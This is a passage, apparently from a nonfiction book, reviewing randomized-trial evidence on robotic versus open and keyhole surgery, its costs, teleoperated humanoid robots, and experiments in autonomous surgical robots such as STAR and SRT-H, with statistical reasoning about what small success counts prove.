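Geoffrey Coughlin and colleagues (2018) reported on the same men two years after surgery. Function was still about equal. Blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in 4 men (3%) after robotic surgery and 13 (9%) after open surgery. The researchers cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from that difference, partly because the trial had not standardized the men's later care and some had received extra cancer treatment.

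One surgeon did all the open operations in this trial and another did all the robotic ones, so the results reflect differences between the surgeons as well as between the techniques. The open surgeon had done more than 1,500 such operations, while the robotic surgeon had done about 200 when the trial began. The robotic surgeon matched this much more experienced colleague, which may be because the robot helped or because the robotic surgeon was very good.

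The iROC trial tested a bigger operation, removal of the bladder for cancer. James Catto and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 338 patients at nine UK hospitals to robotic or open surgery and counted how many of the first 90 days after surgery each patient spent alive and out of hospital. The median was 82 days with the robot and 80 with open surgery, and the adjusted difference of 2.2 days was statistically significant. Blood clots affected 1.9% of the robotic group and 8.3% of the open group, and wound problems affected 5.6% and 16.0% respectively. Rates of cancer recurrence and death were similar after about 18 months.

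### Rectal cancer, compared with keyhole surgery

The prostate and bladder trials can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of small cuts, which ordinary keyhole surgery also uses. Two large rectal cancer trials compared the robot directly with keyhole surgery and got different results.

In ROLARR, 40 surgeons at 29 hospitals in ten countries treated 471 patients between 2011 and 2014. The main outcome was *conversion*, when a surgeon has to abandon the keyhole approach and make a large cut. Surgeons converted 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of keyhole ones. The odds ratio was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21, so chance could explain the difference. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that complications, deaths within 30 days, and bladder and sexual function at six months were also similar.

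The ROLARR researchers expected about 25% of keyhole operations to need conversion, based on an older trial, and planned to detect a halving of that rate. But keyhole surgeons had improved by the time the trial ran. With the formula in "What happens when AI advises on real patients", detecting a fall from 12.2% to 8.1% would take about 850 patients per group, and ROLARR had about 233 per group.

The REAL trial was larger and followed patients for longer. It took place at 11 high-volume centers in eight Chinese provinces, according to Peking University's *REAL Trial Published in JAMA* (2025). The researchers enrolled 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum and analyzed 1,171 of them. They accepted only surgeons who had already finished learning the technique. The main outcome was whether cancer came back in or near the pelvis within three years.

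Rectal cancer came back locally in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after keyhole surgery, according to ESCP's *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026). The *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast events occur in two groups over the whole follow-up, was 0.45 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.92), so local recurrences came at a little under half the rate with the robot. At three years, 87.2% of the robotic group and 83.4% of the keyhole group were alive and free of cancer. Overall survival was 94.7% and 93.0%, a difference that chance could explain.

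Short-term results also favored robotic surgery. BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023) reported that cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in 4% of robotic cases and 7.2% of keyhole cases, and that complications followed 16.2% of robotic operations and 23.1% of keyhole operations. The specialists who examined the tissue didn't know which operation each patient had had, so their expectations can't explain the difference in how often cancer reached the edge. Patients who had robotic surgery also reported better urinary and sexual function, but they knew which operation they had had, and that could have influenced their answers.

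REAL is the best evidence that a surgical robot can improve a cancer outcome compared with keyhole surgery. Using the robot avoided one recurrence for about every 42 operations, though the gain might be smaller in ordinary hospitals. The July 2026 review *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) recommends the robot for middle and low rectal cancer in centers with the expertise and caseload, and expert keyhole surgery elsewhere. It also points out that nobody can fully separate the robot's effect from the surgeon's skill.

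### Two warnings from cervical and gallbladder surgery

An operation with a quicker recovery can still have a worse result. Surgeons had widely adopted keyhole and robotic removal of the uterus for early cervical cancer, largely because nonrandomized studies had suggested it was as good as open surgery. Pedro Ramirez and colleagues (2018) tested this in the LACC trial, *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, which randomly assigned 631 women at 33 hospitals to minimally invasive or open surgery.

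After four and a half years, 86.0% of the minimally invasive group were alive without cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open group. Three-year survival was 93.8% in the minimally invasive group and 99.0% in the open group. The trial stopped enrolling women early because of these differences.

In LACC, 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations (about 45 women) were robotic and the rest were ordinary keyhole surgery, so the trial can't show whether the robot was better or worse than keyhole instruments. Nobody has established why the minimally invasive group did worse, but the main suspected causes apply to both methods, and a robot's wristed instruments would not fix them. The device that surgeons often use to move the uterus may break up the tumor, and the gas in the abdomen may spread cancer cells.

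The second warning comes from gallbladder removal, which surgeons already do quickly and safely by keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery. In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), Stanley Kalata and colleagues studied the Medicare records of 1,026,088 patients who had the operation between 2010 and 2019, when the robotic share rose from 0.1% to 5.2%. Within a year, 0.7% of the robotic surgery patients needed another operation to repair an injured bile duct, compared with 0.2% of the keyhole surgery patients. That is about five extra injuries per 1,000 operations, and a bile duct injury can cause years of illness.

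Nobody assigned these patients at random, so surgeons may have chosen the robot for harder cases. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of gallbladder removals that surgeons in each patient's region had recently done by robot, which affects the chance of having robotic surgery but should have little to do with how sick the patient is. Mullens and colleagues (2025) later found more bile duct injuries with the robot among both low-risk and high-risk patients, which also counts against the idea that harder cases explain the difference.

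The other objection is that many of the surgeons must have been new to the robot, since its use was growing so fast. Comparing regions doesn't help here, because a region where the robot was spreading quickly would also have had the most beginners. If inexperience is the cause, the extra injuries should become less common as surgeons practice. Patients would still have been injured while surgeons learned, in an operation where the robot offered little benefit.

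### Knee replacement

Before a robotic joint replacement, software uses a scan to plan where each bone cut should go. With the common type of robot, the surgeon holds a saw attached to a robotic arm, and the arm resists if the saw strays outside the plan. Other types cut the bone by themselves. Bone suits this approach because it is rigid and stays where the scan shows it.

The robots cut more accurately. Stuart Bell and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 139 patients in Glasgow to partial knee replacement with or without a robotic arm and checked the results with CT scans. The slope of the shinbone implant was within two degrees of the plan in 80% of the robotic knees and 22% of the others. But five years later, Matthew Banger and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between the groups in pain or function.

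The longest trial had the same result for full knee replacement. Young-Hoo Kim and colleagues (2020) followed 1,348 patients in South Korea for at least ten years after surgery. One surgeon operated on all of them, half with a robot that mills the bone autonomously. Function was about the same in both groups, and about 98% of the implants in each were still in place at 15 years.

The robot's greater precision did not bring a better result, possibly because being a few degrees off makes little difference in a knee, or because the plan the robot followed was not the best one for that patient. Similarly, the AI in the Kenyan clinics improved the notes without measurably improving recovery.

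### Why the results differ

| Study | Robot compared with | Outcome | Without robot | With robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, prostate | Open surgery | Urinary function at 12 weeks, out of 100 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| iROC, bladder | Open surgery | Days alive and out of hospital, out of 90 | 80 | 82 |
| ROLARR, rectum | Keyhole surgery | Conversion to open surgery | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| REAL, rectum | Keyhole surgery | Cancer back near the pelvis at three years | 4.0% | 1.6% |
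| South Korea, knee | Surgery by hand | Implants still in place at 15 years | 98% | 98% |

Results vary partly because trials compare robots with different kinds of surgery. Compared with open surgery, robotic surgery has all the benefits of small cuts, such as less bleeding and fewer wound infections. Keyhole surgery already has those benefits, so a robot can improve on it only through better vision and better instruments, and the gains should be smaller. In Germany, the LAP-01 trial randomly assigned 782 men to robotic or keyhole prostate removal. Three months later, 54% of the robotic group and 46% of the keyhole group had regained bladder control, a real but modest gain.

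Surgeons' experience matters at least as much. ROLARR required surgeons to have done only ten robotic operations for rectal cancer beforehand. According to *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, the typical patient's surgeon had done about 50 robotic operations, compared with 91 keyhole ones, and each surgeon operated on patients in both groups. The robot's advantage appeared to grow with the surgeon's robotic experience. REAL included only surgeons who were past the learning stage. *Essential Updates 2024–2026*, a review of bowel cancer surgery, also notes that ROLARR took place in an early phase of robotic surgery.

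Unlike ROLARR, REAL left out cancers high in the rectum, where the robot helps less. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* gives this and the larger sample as the likely reasons that REAL found significantly fewer conversions with the robot (1.7% against 3.9%). But REAL's patients were much slimmer, with an average BMI of 23.5 against 28.1 in ROLARR, and the robot is supposed to help most with heavier patients. A trial with REAL's surgeons and ROLARR's patients might show a larger benefit than either trial did.

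If the robot mainly helps surgeons who are already expert with it, it is unlikely to substitute for skill, and a hospital couldn't make up for a shortage of good surgeons by buying one.

Some outcomes are also already so good that a robot could improve them only slightly. If a knee implant lasts 15 years in 98% of patients, no robot could do much better, and even a perfect robot could have prevented at most four recurrences per 100 patients in the REAL trial.

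The newest meta-analyses agree that robotic surgery reduces conversions to open surgery. *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, from February 2026, found that conversions in rectal surgery were 56% less common with the robot, while overall complications were almost identical. A pooled analysis of 15 randomized trials, cited by Silva-Vaz and colleagues, found 47% fewer conversions but no significant difference in leaks or infections. But these analyses rely on many of the same patients. *Comparative Efficacy of Robotic-Assisted Versus Laparoscopic Resection for Colorectal Cancer*, from January 2026, covers 13 trials with 2,965 patients, 1,171 of them from the REAL trial. Meta-analyses that all include REAL do not independently confirm its results.

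Much of the evidence outside bowel surgery comes from non-randomized studies. *Perioperative Outcomes in Robotic, Laparoscopic, and Open Distal Pancreatectomy* pools studies of operations to remove part of the pancreas. The odds of conversion to open surgery were 59% lower with the robot than with keyhole surgery. But robotic surgery patients were younger on average than open surgery patients, which suggests that surgeons were choosing who got the robot.

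### Time and money

Robotic operations usually take longer, partly because staff have to connect the arms. In ROLARR the average was 299 minutes with the robot and 261 without it. In the pancreas studies, the robot added about 18 minutes compared with keyhole surgery. But Minna Mäenpää and colleagues (2016) in Finland found that the robot was faster for uterine cancer surgery, with a median of 139 minutes against 170. Theirs is one of the eight randomized trials of this surgery that *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer* reviews.

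In the ROLARR trial, care cost an estimated $13,688 per patient with the robot and $12,556 without it, a difference of $1,132. Most of the difference came from operating-room time and instruments. These estimates exclude buying and maintaining the robot, which the researchers costed separately. A robot that cost $1.55 million to buy and $125,000 a year to maintain would cost $2.425 million over seven years, or about $1,611 per operation if it were used for about 1,505 operations in that time.

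Surgeons use the robots more intensively now. At 10,000 procedures a day on nearly 12,000 machines, each robot does roughly 300 a year, or 2,100 in seven years. At the same prices, the machine then costs about $1,150 per operation. With the $1,132 added, robotic surgery costs about $2,300 more than keyhole surgery. If the robot prevents one recurrence in every 42 operations, as in REAL, each recurrence prevented costs roughly $95,000. This is only a rough guide, because it combines costs from Britain and America with results from China, and newer robots may cost more. Many health systems might consider that worth paying, since recurrent rectal cancer is painful, expensive to treat and often fatal, but the extra $2,300 is hard to justify for gallbladder removal.

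Newer studies are more favorable to the robot. Silva-Vaz and colleagues describe a national Spanish study, ROBOCOSTES, in which robotic rectal surgery cost about €920 more per patient, but the researchers judged the extra cost worthwhile because patients had a better quality of life. Other hospitals have reported much larger gaps, such as €17,663 against €14,089 for a hospital stay at one center. The case for replacing surgeons assumes that a machine can do the work for less money, but a teleoperated robot still needs a surgeon, so its cost is added to the surgeon's pay.

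### Humanoid robots at the operating table

A much cheaper kind of robot might change that calculation. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Liang, Thareja and colleagues report that surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robots were Unitree G1s, a general-purpose Chinese model, and held ordinary types of keyhole instrument with custom adapters. The surgeon wore a headset showing the view from inside the pig and moved a pair of controllers. Surgeons directed every movement, as The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* pointed out.

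The two main technical problems were precision and delay. A da Vinci arm pivots mechanically around the cut in the skin, but the humanoid had to find the cut with its camera and calculate its movements around it. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed about 1.3 millimeters from a straight line, close to the 1 millimeter typical of surgical robots. When it traced a circle 80 millimeters across, it was off by 10.4 millimeters, more than the usual width of the main bile duct. A surgeon watching the screen can correct much of that error. The robot's hand followed the surgeon's with a delay of 156 milliseconds, just above the 150 that researchers consider desirable.

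Thirteen surgeons also tried a standard training exercise, moving six small objects across a board and back. They took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held wristed instruments. The humanoid's lead over the hand-held instruments is less impressive than it sounds because the surgeons were probably struggling with unfamiliar tools. They had about five minutes to get used to each system, and the exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds.

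Both pig operations succeeded. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, partly because it drifted slightly and the pig's breathing moved the cuts. Some bile spilled and the liver bled a little in the second operation, and the team dealt with both.

The robots did less of the work than some accounts suggest. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one of the operations as performed by two humanoids side by side. According to the paper, the second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, and a human assistant did most of that work in both operations. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and clipped the duct and artery by ordinary keyhole surgery.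 The university also quotes Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, saying the humanoid is just as precise as a specialized surgical robot, but the bench tests and the training exercise contradict this.

If teleoperated humanoid robots reached patients, they would mainly change where robotic surgery can happen. Specialized systems weigh about 1,800 pounds and cost from half a million to several million dollars, according to Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Controlled By Surgeons Did World-First Operation On Live Pigs* (2026), while the humanoid weighs 60 pounds and costs far less. A medical version would lose some of that price advantage because it would have to cover the costs of regulation and liability. The San Diego team imagines surgeons operating remotely on patients in small rural hospitals, disaster zones and battlefields. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated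 Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that the researchers consider clinical use years away.

Operating from a distance would add to a delay that is already too long. It would also require someone at the bedside who could open the patient quickly if the robot failed or an artery started to bleed, and a place that has such a person has less need for a distant surgeon. Each operation would still take up a surgeon's time, though a surgeon who didn't have to travel could do more of them.

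The humanoid robot may threaten the bedside assistant's job more than the surgeon's. Michael Yip, one of the engineers, told the university that one goal is an autonomous surgical assistant, and the team also expects the robot to fetch tools and clean the room. Holding a camera steady is much easier to automate than deciding what to cut. Many trainee surgeons also spend their first years in the operating room holding the camera, which lets them watch the operations they will later have to do.

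## Robots that operate without a surgeon's hands

The FDA cleared its first surgical robot in 1993, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The robot, AESOP, was an arm that positioned the camera during keyhole surgery. Letting a machine cut, clip or sew by itself is a much bigger step. Surgeons allow it in a few operations, such as reshaping the eye with a laser, but not in gallbladder removal or other ordinary surgery on abdominal organs.

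### Six levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, modeled on those engineers use for driverless cars. The table paraphrases their definitions and adds examples. SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017) and The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) also set out the definitions.

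| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Da Vinci, copying hand movements |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement that the surgeon controls throughout | Knee robot whose arm resists if the saw leaves the plan |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a particular task by itself | Robot that mills bone to the surgeon's plan |
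| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan, then carries it out once a person approves | STAR, which sews pig intestine |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | None in ordinary use |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without supervision | None |

Other writers assign the levels differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, puts the da Vinci at level 1 and reports that 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at that level and 6% at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery, bone milling and radiosurgery at level 4, because the machine acts on the tissue while the surgeon only watches. By the definitions above, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon makes all of them before the laser fires, so level 2 fits better. Claims that surgery has "already reached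 level 4" usually depend on this difference in how levels are assigned.

### Operations that machines already carry out

In laser eye surgery, the surgeon measures the eye, enters the correction and holds the eye in place under the machine. A laser cuts a thin flap in the cornea, the surgeon folds the flap back, and another laser removes a programmed pattern of tissue underneath, usually in less than a minute. A tracker shifts the beam to follow small eye movements and stops it if the eye moves too far.

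Radiosurgery destroys a brain tumor with narrow beams of radiation from many directions, which add up to a damaging dose only where they cross. A frame or mask keeps the head still. Doctors and physicists choose the dose and the angles beforehand, and the machine delivers the radiation while staff watch.

Bone-milling robots, like the one in the South Korean knee trial, also work from a plan that the surgeon approves on a scan. The surgeon then touches points on the exposed bone with a probe so that the software can match the scan to the patient's leg, and the robot cuts the bone to fit the implant.

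Hair transplants are a low-stakes example, because a badly aimed cut wastes only a few hairs. The ARTAS robot, which the FDA cleared in 2011, uses cameras to find small groups of hairs at the back of the scalp and cuts around each group with a round punch, following the angle of the hair. A frame keeps the skin taut, and the software uses marks on the frame to locate the skin.

In all these operations, the target is rigid or held still. A person finalizes the plan before the machine starts, and there is little bleeding to hide the target. The machine can stop at almost any point without endangering the patient.

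Aquablation uses a jet of water to cut away excess tissue from an enlarged prostate, which is soft and bleeds. The surgeon inserts the instrument through the urethra and uses ultrasound to draw the boundary of the tissue to remove. The machine then moves the jet within that boundary. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites Aquablation as evidence that a robot can complete an operation by itself if people supply the input and the plan.

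Aquablation also shows that automating one step can save little time overall. In a randomized trial of 181 men by Peter Gilling and colleagues (2018), removing the tissue took an average of 4 minutes with the water jet and 27 minutes with the usual electric loop. The whole operation still took 33 minutes with the water jet, compared with 36 with the loop, because the surgeon had to place the instruments, draw the plan and stop the bleeding.

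### Why soft tissue is harder

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article about autonomous surgery, compares an operation to driving. The instruments are the car, the surgeon's technique is the driving style, and the patient's anatomy is the road with its buildings, pedestrians and garbage bins. Engineers have made most of their progress on the instruments.

A scan of the abdomen taken before surgery is an unreliable guide for a robot because the organs shift when the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas. The organs also move with every breath, the intestines contract by themselves, and tissue changes shape when an instrument pulls on it. Organs that need different treatment can have similar color and texture. Anatomy also varies between people, so the artery to the gallbladder may branch early in one patient and cross in front of the duct in another.

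Bleeding makes these problems worse because blood from a small artery can cover the view in seconds, and the robot would then have to find the source without seeing it. An experienced surgeon using hand-held instruments can feel when tissue is about to tear, while most experimental robots work mainly from camera images.

A robot can remove a badly placed clip and try again, much as an insulin pump corrects for its last dose, but it can't undo a cut through the main bile duct. The most important steps therefore have to be checked before the robot performs them.

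### STAR, which sews intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was for years the best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery. It performs *anastomosis*, joining two cut ends of intestine with a ring of stitches. A leak from the join can be fatal, so the spacing and depth of the stitches matter. In 2016, Azad Shademan and colleagues first showed that STAR could work in pigs, on intestine brought out through an open cut.

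By 2022 the team, led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University, had moved the operation inside the abdomen. The researchers marked the intestine with near-infrared fluorescent dye, and a special endoscope tracked the marks and measured the tissue in three dimensions. The software used these measurements to propose where to stitch, and the robot sewed after a person approved the plan. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review, places STAR at level 3 for this reason.

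In four live pigs, STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. However, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that it placed only 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt. The rest needed at least one more try. Extra needle holes damage the tissue, though they are a smaller problem than a leak.

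Krieger said STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, which he compared to driving along a carefully mapped route, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*. His group's next system worked without marked tissue or a fixed plan.

### SRT-H, which clips and cuts

Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal by copying people (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*, July 2025). This method, *imitation learning*, needs recordings that pair the camera picture with the exact movements of the instruments. A neural network learns from these recordings to produce the movements that the person made in response to each picture.

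#### The training recordings

The group recorded about 17 hours of work on 34 pig gallbladders and divided it into roughly 16,000 short demonstrations. Johns Hopkins's announcement, as carried by Healthcare in Europe, says the system learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. But *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which published the training data, reports that the people at the controls were two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident.

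The 16,000 movements used to train the system came from only 34 gallbladders, so it had few examples of anatomy to learn from. To get the most out of each organ, the assistants repeated every task on it an average of nearly 30 times, using clips that didn't lock and scissors that they didn't close.

For many of the recordings, the assistants deliberately started with the instruments in the wrong place, such as beside the duct instead of around it, and then showed how to recover.

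#### Two models, one giving instructions to the other

SRT-H (the letters stand for Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy) uses two neural networks of the type behind ChatGPT. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the upper model receives the five latest pictures from the main camera.
2. It produces an instruction in words for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
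3. It also produces a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot needs correcting.
4. If the signal is yes, the lower model receives the correction. Otherwise it receives the task.
5. The lower model combines the words with pictures from the main camera and from small cameras on the instruments, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

The instructions are in plain language, so a person can replace them by speaking. The upper model identified the right next task 97% of the time and correctly detected whether the robot needed correcting 95% of the time. It picked the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time, but a wrong one probably did little harm because the model issued a new instruction three seconds later.

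Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot correcting its mistakes. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the upper model redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots the tube or fails to grab the gallbladder, then recovers. The researchers argue that building a robot that can recover from small mistakes is a better goal than building one that never makes them.

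#### What it did by itself

SRT-H did the clipping and cutting, which the researchers divided into 17 tasks. One instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder. The other puts three clips on the left-hand tube, usually the cystic duct, and cuts between them, then does the same to the right-hand tube, usually the artery. In the remaining tasks, the second instrument returns to its starting position after each clip or cut.

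The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It also worked when the researchers changed the starting position or dyed the tissue red to look like blood. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but its instruments traveled a shorter distance and moved more smoothly. People reloaded the clips and swapped the tools, as a nurse normally would.

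The organs came from a supplier, with the gallbladder still attached to the liver. There was no breathing or bleeding, although the university's announcement refers to a "lifelike patient". During the training recordings, a clamp stopped bile from leaking, a rack supported the liver, and a third robot arm held everything almost upright so that the tubes were easy to see.

More importantly, people had already done the dissection, clearing away tissue until both tubes were in plain view. Surgeons do this to make sure they are not about to cut the main bile duct, and most of the judgment in a gallbladder removal goes into this step. The robot then had to clip the tubes on the left and right, which is correct only if the dissection has exposed the correct ones.

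Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs from the dataset because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. Surgeons can't exclude such patients, so they would need either to train the robot to handle these exceptions or to recognize them in time to take over.

Kim and colleagues call their result *step-level autonomy*, meaning that the robot carries out a defined stretch of the operation while people do the rest. The experiment supports this claim better than the broader one Krieger made to his university, that the work moves from robots that can execute tasks to "robots that truly understand surgical procedures". The result was still a large advance on STAR. The robot was an ordinary da Vinci, the tissue had no marks, and the software handled a sequence lasting minutes with nobody guiding it.

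### Live animals

On December 24, 2025, the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot used its Toumai robot for a bile duct operation on a live 30-kilogram pig, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, which drew on a company statement. An AI model called Neuron controlled the robot, which clamped and cut the duct.

The company's own figures contradict the headline. Tech360.tv reported that the robot completed 88% of the surgical steps by itself, and Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* described it as doing "nearly the entire procedure". The value of the result depends on what the other 12% included. If people found and exposed the duct, the robot did much the same part of the operation as SRT-H, though in harder conditions. A company statement about one pig is also weak evidence of reliability.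 The Toumai robot received European clearance in June 2026, but as a teleoperated robot, according to *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod* (Chen, 2026).

Two academic groups have described their animal tests in more detail. In 2025 a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that a robot had pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel by itself in a live animal. These are tasks for a surgical assistant, and the software had learned them in simulation.

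In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used robots to remove the appendix from live rabbits. A surgeon in Seoul first operated on four rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, each fitted with a small sensor unit that recorded its position, angle and grip. The team trained a model on the 849 usable demonstrations from these operations, then let it control two general-purpose robot arms and the electric current that cuts tissue in four other rabbits.

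The robot finished the operation in three of the four rabbits. The surgeon had to tell it when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it, because the software meant to recognize the phase failed with the camera used in these operations. The current could flow only if five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument had closed on something and that a person had enabled the current. Three out of four is a good result for a first attempt, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

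As of early December 2026, no one had reported an AI system cutting a patient's abdominal organs on its own initiative. The thoracic surgery review found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people. In September 2026, Nordqvist wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

### How much eight successes prove

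Suppose a robot fails in a share $p$ of operations. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is $(1-p)^8$. The highest failure rate that would still produce eight successes at least one time in 20 is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

So SRT-H's perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. The same calculation gives 95% for a single success, like the Toumai operation.

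Counting the tasks separately looks more impressive, since SRT-H did 17 tasks on 8 organs, or 136 tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, that rules out failure rates above about 2.2% per task. But the errors add up over an operation. A robot that does each task correctly 99% of the time completes all 17 only 84% of the time:

$$0.99^{17} \approx 0.84$$

To complete 99% of operations, it would need to succeed at each task about 99.94% of the time.

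Recent experiments also show failures accumulating from step to step. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) tested a robot on picking up a needle and passing it from one instrument to the other. The robot reached the needle every time, picked it up 90% of the time and took a new grip in 66.7% of the attempts that got that far. The whole sequence therefore worked 60% of the time, and a complete stitch would need more steps.

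A robot that can recover from its errors completes far more operations. Suppose a robot gets each task wrong 5% of the time on the first try. Without recovery, it would complete all 17 tasks in 42% of operations. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.5% of tasks end in failure, and it completes 92% of operations. This is the best argument for SRT-H's design, but it applies only to errors the robot can repair, which excludes a cut in the wrong place.

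Serious injuries are much rarer than failures to finish, so proving safety takes many more operations. In the Medicare study of gallbladder removal, about 0.2% of patients who had keyhole surgery needed a repair to the bile duct. To be 95% sure that a robot's rate of serious injury is below 0.2%, researchers would need a run of $n$ operations without one, where

$$0.998^{n} = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1{,}500$$

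A robot exactly as safe as surgeons would fail this test about 19 times in 20, because at a true injury rate of 0.2% it would cause about three injuries in 1,500 operations on average. Even a robot twice as safe would pass less than a quarter of the time. Researchers could design the test to allow a few injuries, but they would then need several thousand operations.

American surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so a trial could easily find a few thousand patients, but its results would be hard to interpret. A surgeon would stand by during each operation and stop the robot when it was about to do harm. Patients would want this, but it would hide how often the robot would injure them on its own. Researchers would have to count the interventions and judge what would have happened without them. Companies testing driverless cars faced a similar problem with their safety drivers.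 During the trial, each robotic operation would take at least as much of a surgeon's time as an ordinary one.

### Where the training data will come from

Developers of autonomous robots expect more data to solve most of these problems, as it did for programs that read scans. Surgeons did about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025, according to Yee and colleagues, and the robot can record every movement as the surgeon works. Hospitals also hold many videos of keyhole operations done with hand-held instruments. Simulators could add unlimited practice operations without putting anyone at risk.

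Video is the cheapest source, but it doesn't record the instruments' movements directly, so software has to estimate each instrument's position from a flat picture. Yee and colleagues report that the best methods are off by 2.6 to 3.0 millimeters when nothing blocks the view, and by 5.4 to 12.4 millimeters when something does. In their simulations, the model lifted the appendix in 19% of attempts when a timing fault in the depth sensor caused an average error of 2.7 millimeters, and in 81% after they corrected the fault.

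*SurgVIL* (2026) nonetheless trains robots on movements that software has estimated from video. Yee and colleagues put the position error of those estimates, and of a similar method called SurgiPose, at 6 to 12 millimeters. That is at least twice the error that made most of their own model's simulated lifts fail. Until the estimates improve, a robot may be able to learn from video what to do next, but not exactly where to put the instrument.

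Simulation has a stronger record than video so far, because the Hong Kong team's robot learned its three tasks in simulation and then did them in a living animal. But simulators still model soft tissue poorly. They have to calculate how an organ stretches, tears and bleeds, and the robot learns the wrong movements from small errors in those calculations. Yee and colleagues call the transfer from simulated to real soft tissue unreliable, and used their own simulator only to choose among 31 designs.

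Other developers train a neural network on surgical videos to predict what the camera will show after each movement, so they don't have to write out the physics. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes such a simulator for testing robots on gallbladder tasks. Its instructions for human graders include a rule for simulated scenes that break the laws of physics, so this evidently happens.

Simulation could be most useful for providing examples of mistakes. The SRT-H team created thousands of mistakes on purpose, which nobody can do in a patient, and expert surgeons make too few to fill a training set. Recordings from millions of da Vinci operations will therefore show plenty of good technique but few of the situations in which a robot most needs to know what to do. A recording of a severe bleed also provides only one example, but a simulator that could model bleeding well could replay that bleed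 a thousand times with different anatomy each time.

Data from dead tissue seem to help less than one might hope. Yee and colleagues trained a model first on rabbit cadavers and then on live rabbits, and it made the same decisions in live animals as a model that had not been trained on cadavers. They also found that the designs that best reproduced the surgeon's recorded movements, which is the usual test, tended to be less safe when they controlled the robot, so a developer could improve the test score and end up with a more dangerous machine.

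The general-purpose robot models that do well at household tasks have not transferred to surgery yet. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on 120 demonstrations of gripping a loop of bowel where the surgeon points and holding it taut, which is a surgical assistant's task. Neither model completed the task in 20 attempts on a plastic model of the bowel, and one made movements that could have injured a patient. A much smaller network, with a separate part for each phase of the task, succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. Without further training, it also succeeded in 80% of attempts on real pig bowel.

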